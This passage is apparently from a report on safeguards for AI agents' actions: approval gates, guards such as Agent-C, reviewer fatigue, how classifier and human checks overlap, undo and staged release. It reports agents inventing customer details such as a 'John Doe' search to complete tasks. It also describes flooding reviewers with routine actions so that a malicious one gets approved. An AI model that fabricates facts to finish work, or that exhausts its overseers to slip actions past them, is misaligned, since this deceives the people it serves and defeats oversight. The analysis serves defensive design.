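Sah and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that agents invented customers' details. In one ungated run, a customer didn't want to give identifying information, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task without establishing who the customer was. Such inventions made up over 93 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on the retail tasks.

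The gate's published instructions were to approve every search for a customer's identity, so it would probably have approved a search with an invented name. A program that compared each name with what the customer had typed could have refused the search, and Sah and colleagues recommend a check of this kind.

The second reason is that agents recovered poorly from a block, though most of the failures seem to come from weak agents rather than from the blocks. Only about a fifth of GPT-OSS-20B's airline runs with an intervention ended in success. But the agents completed only 21.3 percent of tasks even when nothing went wrong, compared with 18.7 percent when the gate rejected something and there was no other error.

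The evidence for a "tax" on safe completion is therefore weaker than the name suggests. Dantas and colleagues say that enforcement reduces the safe success rate, but in the table the rate is the same or slightly higher with the gate. The increase in computing is clearer, with gated agents using 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), partly because of the added planning step. Nobody has replicated the study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

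Results for Agent-C, which steers a model towards a permitted tool call, are much more encouraging. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent with GPT-5, as described earlier, and from 71.8 to 75.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same benchmark.

Agent-C also helped Qwen3-32B, a smaller and far weaker model than those. Its completion rate on the retail tasks was 25.5 percent with no guard, 37.4 percent with AgentSpec, which only rejected bad calls in this test, and 53.3 percent with Agent-C. The two guards also differ in the rules they can express, so the gap isn't due only to the alternative call. Still, the result is further evidence that a gate should give the agent an allowed alternative.

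When the agent runs out of attempts, Agent-C returns an error and takes no action, while the gate that Sah and colleagues tested let the last proposal through. This happened in fewer than 1.5 percent of gated runs, so it barely affected the results, but a gate for consequential actions should block the proposal instead.

Blocking an agent's actions can reduce the computing it uses. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area and can discard them together. Rejecting risky groups of changes cut the average task time by 7.5 percent, even counting the time spent waiting for approval, because the agent stopped before taking further steps. Part of the reduction came from leaving work unfinished, which someone may still have to do.

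### Reviewers' attention as a budget

If a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, the cost rule seems to favour asking a person about almost everything. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested policies on 125 actions by coding agents, counting a forbidden action that was allowed as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The best policy by that measure was to escalate nearly every action.

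That calculation assumes that the reviewer never tires. Turan then simulated one who does:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly, n is the number of requests they have already reviewed, and C is their capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is always right for the first 25 requests, right half the time after 50, and right a fifth of the time from 65 onwards.

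| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything is less safe than escalating about two-thirds of the actions, because harmless requests use up attention needed for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In the simulation, when the gate escalated most routine actions, 50 of them were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. When the gate escalated only about a quarter of routine actions, the attack didn't work until there were roughly 100 of them.

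No people took part, and the result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers get worse. The assumed reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most dangerous commands from the start. Turan labelled two-thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far larger share than in ordinary work. The percentages in the table therefore don't show how much a real company should escalate.

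The cost rule should also count the attention that asking a person takes away from later requests. In Turan's simulation, each request beyond the reviewer's capacity lowers the chance of catching a later danger by two percentage points. If a $10,000 mistake is still to come, one unnecessary request beyond that capacity adds an expected cost of $200 on top of the reviewer's time.

### Do the checks add up?

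A company might hope that a person will catch what the classifier misses. If two checks fail independently, the share of dangerous actions that pass both is the product of their miss rates. Anthropic reported enough about its experiment with 1,053 testers to test this. In 800 cases only the classifier blocked the dangerous command, and in six cases only the tester did. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

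| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0 percent. If either the tester or the classifier could block a command, 110 would still get through, or 10.4 percent. If the two checks' misses were independent, 9.5 percent would get through. These percentages are calculated from the published counts, and Anthropic did not test the two checks as a combined system.

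Testers blocked 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2 percent of those it missed. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance if the cases are independent. Some commands may look harmless to both people and models.

In ordinary work, adding such a reviewer would help very little. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, people would have to review about 175,000 actions to catch one that the classifier had missed, which would take nearly 800 hours at 16 seconds each. This is a rough estimate that combines different studies, and more careful reviewers would do better, but asking people to approve every action still seems hard to justify.

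Showing people only the commands that the classifier blocks is dangerous if their approval overrides the block, even though it seems more efficient. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier stopped. Releasing those commands would have raised the combined miss rate from 11.0 to 87.0 percent. People might look harder at a request marked as blocked, but the experiment didn't test this. Until someone tests it, a quick click shouldn't be enough to release a blocked action.

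### Undo, delay and staged release

Making a mistake less damaging can be better than trying harder to detect it. If the supplier can fully reverse an action, L falls to the cost of reversing it plus any harm in the meantime, and an expensive gate may no longer be worthwhile.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0 for those that only read to R4 for those that nobody can take back. To count as exactly reversible (R1), an action has to meet three conditions:

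- a complete record of the earlier state exists
- whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen or acted on the change

In class R2, someone can repair the damage but a small, acceptable difference remains. Their gate asks for approval from R2 upwards.

Sorting actions this way didn't save reviewers any work when Waghmare and Sufi applied it to recorded runs. Across 1,209 harmless runs, their gate would have triggered 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule requiring approval before every change. One likely reason is that few actions are exactly reversible. Of the 203 tools in their list that do more than read, they rated only 31 as R1.

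Undo can also cause new damage. In their tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits. Merging the two versions kept those edits if they were in a separate paragraph, but couldn't resolve overlapping edits. Someone therefore has to test the undo before relying on it in place of a gate.

Little research on agents covers how to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to reverse external effects such as payments were rarer still. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the current state before every destructive action, but recommends human approval for irreversible external actions. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before asking for approval, so the reviewer can see how a mistake would be repaired.

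Delay helps when new information may arrive. The supplier could hold every disconnection for 48 hours and send the household a message asking whether anyone there depends on electricity for their health. A household that replies gives the supplier information it couldn't get by checking the account. The delay costs the supplier two more days of unpaid electricity, and it doesn't protect households that don't receive the message or can't answer it.

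In a staged release, the agent acts on a few cases first, and someone examines the results before it continues. This limits the damage from a fault that affects many cases, such as Robodebt's income averaging or Knight's faulty server. If the supplier's new rule wrongly selects 200 households, starting with ten means only ten are affected before someone checks. Staged release does much less to protect a single household with a dialysis patient, which could be among the first ten or the only one on the list in danger.

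### The order of checks

Cost is one reason to put exact rules first. If an action must pass two checks, and neither check affects what the other stops, it costs less on average to start with the one that costs less per action stopped. A rule that costs a tenth of a cent per check and stops 1 percent of actions costs $0.10 per action stopped. A person who costs $1 per check and stops 5 percent of actions costs $20 per action stopped, so the rule should go first even though it stops fewer actions.

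The other reason is that each check can use what the previous ones have established. For a consequential action, a sensible order is:

1. **Exact rules.** Software confirms the notices, dates, flag and spending limits. This is quick and predictable, and it removes clear violations before anyone spends money or attention on them.
2. **Provenance.** The gate confirms that the facts used by the rules came from trusted sources. This is where a second notice known only from an email should stop the disconnection.
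3. **A model.** It reads the call notes and looks for dangers that the rules don't mention. It should be able to hold an action, but a favourable verdict shouldn't cancel an objection from the first two checks.
4. **A person.** They see the action's effects and the reasons for doubt, and have the time to investigate and the authority to refuse.

Most actions don't need all four. For the supplier's agent, the division might be:

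| Action | What it should wait for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an account | Exact rules | Nothing changes, although the agent could later leak what it reads |
| Change email preferences | Exact rules | Staff can restore the old setting |
| Send a payment reminder | Exact rules, provenance and a short delay | Staff can cancel the reminder before it goes out |
| Refund a customer | Exact rules, provenance and a model, plus a person above a set amount | The supplier may not get the money back |
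| Disconnect a household | All four, and a 48-hour delay | Nobody can undo missed dialysis |

Ethical review comes first, because someone has to decide whether the agent may propose disconnections at all, whose losses count, and how many harmless delays are acceptable to prevent one death. Asking an employee these questions for each account would be slow, and the answers would vary between employees.

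The reviewers should also handle cases that the policy doesn't settle, and change the policy when the same problem recurs. For example, if staff often can't reach anyone at addresses where an old note mentions a dialysis machine, the reviewers could decide that the power stays on until someone has visited. Employees then wouldn't have to weigh their targets against a patient's safety.
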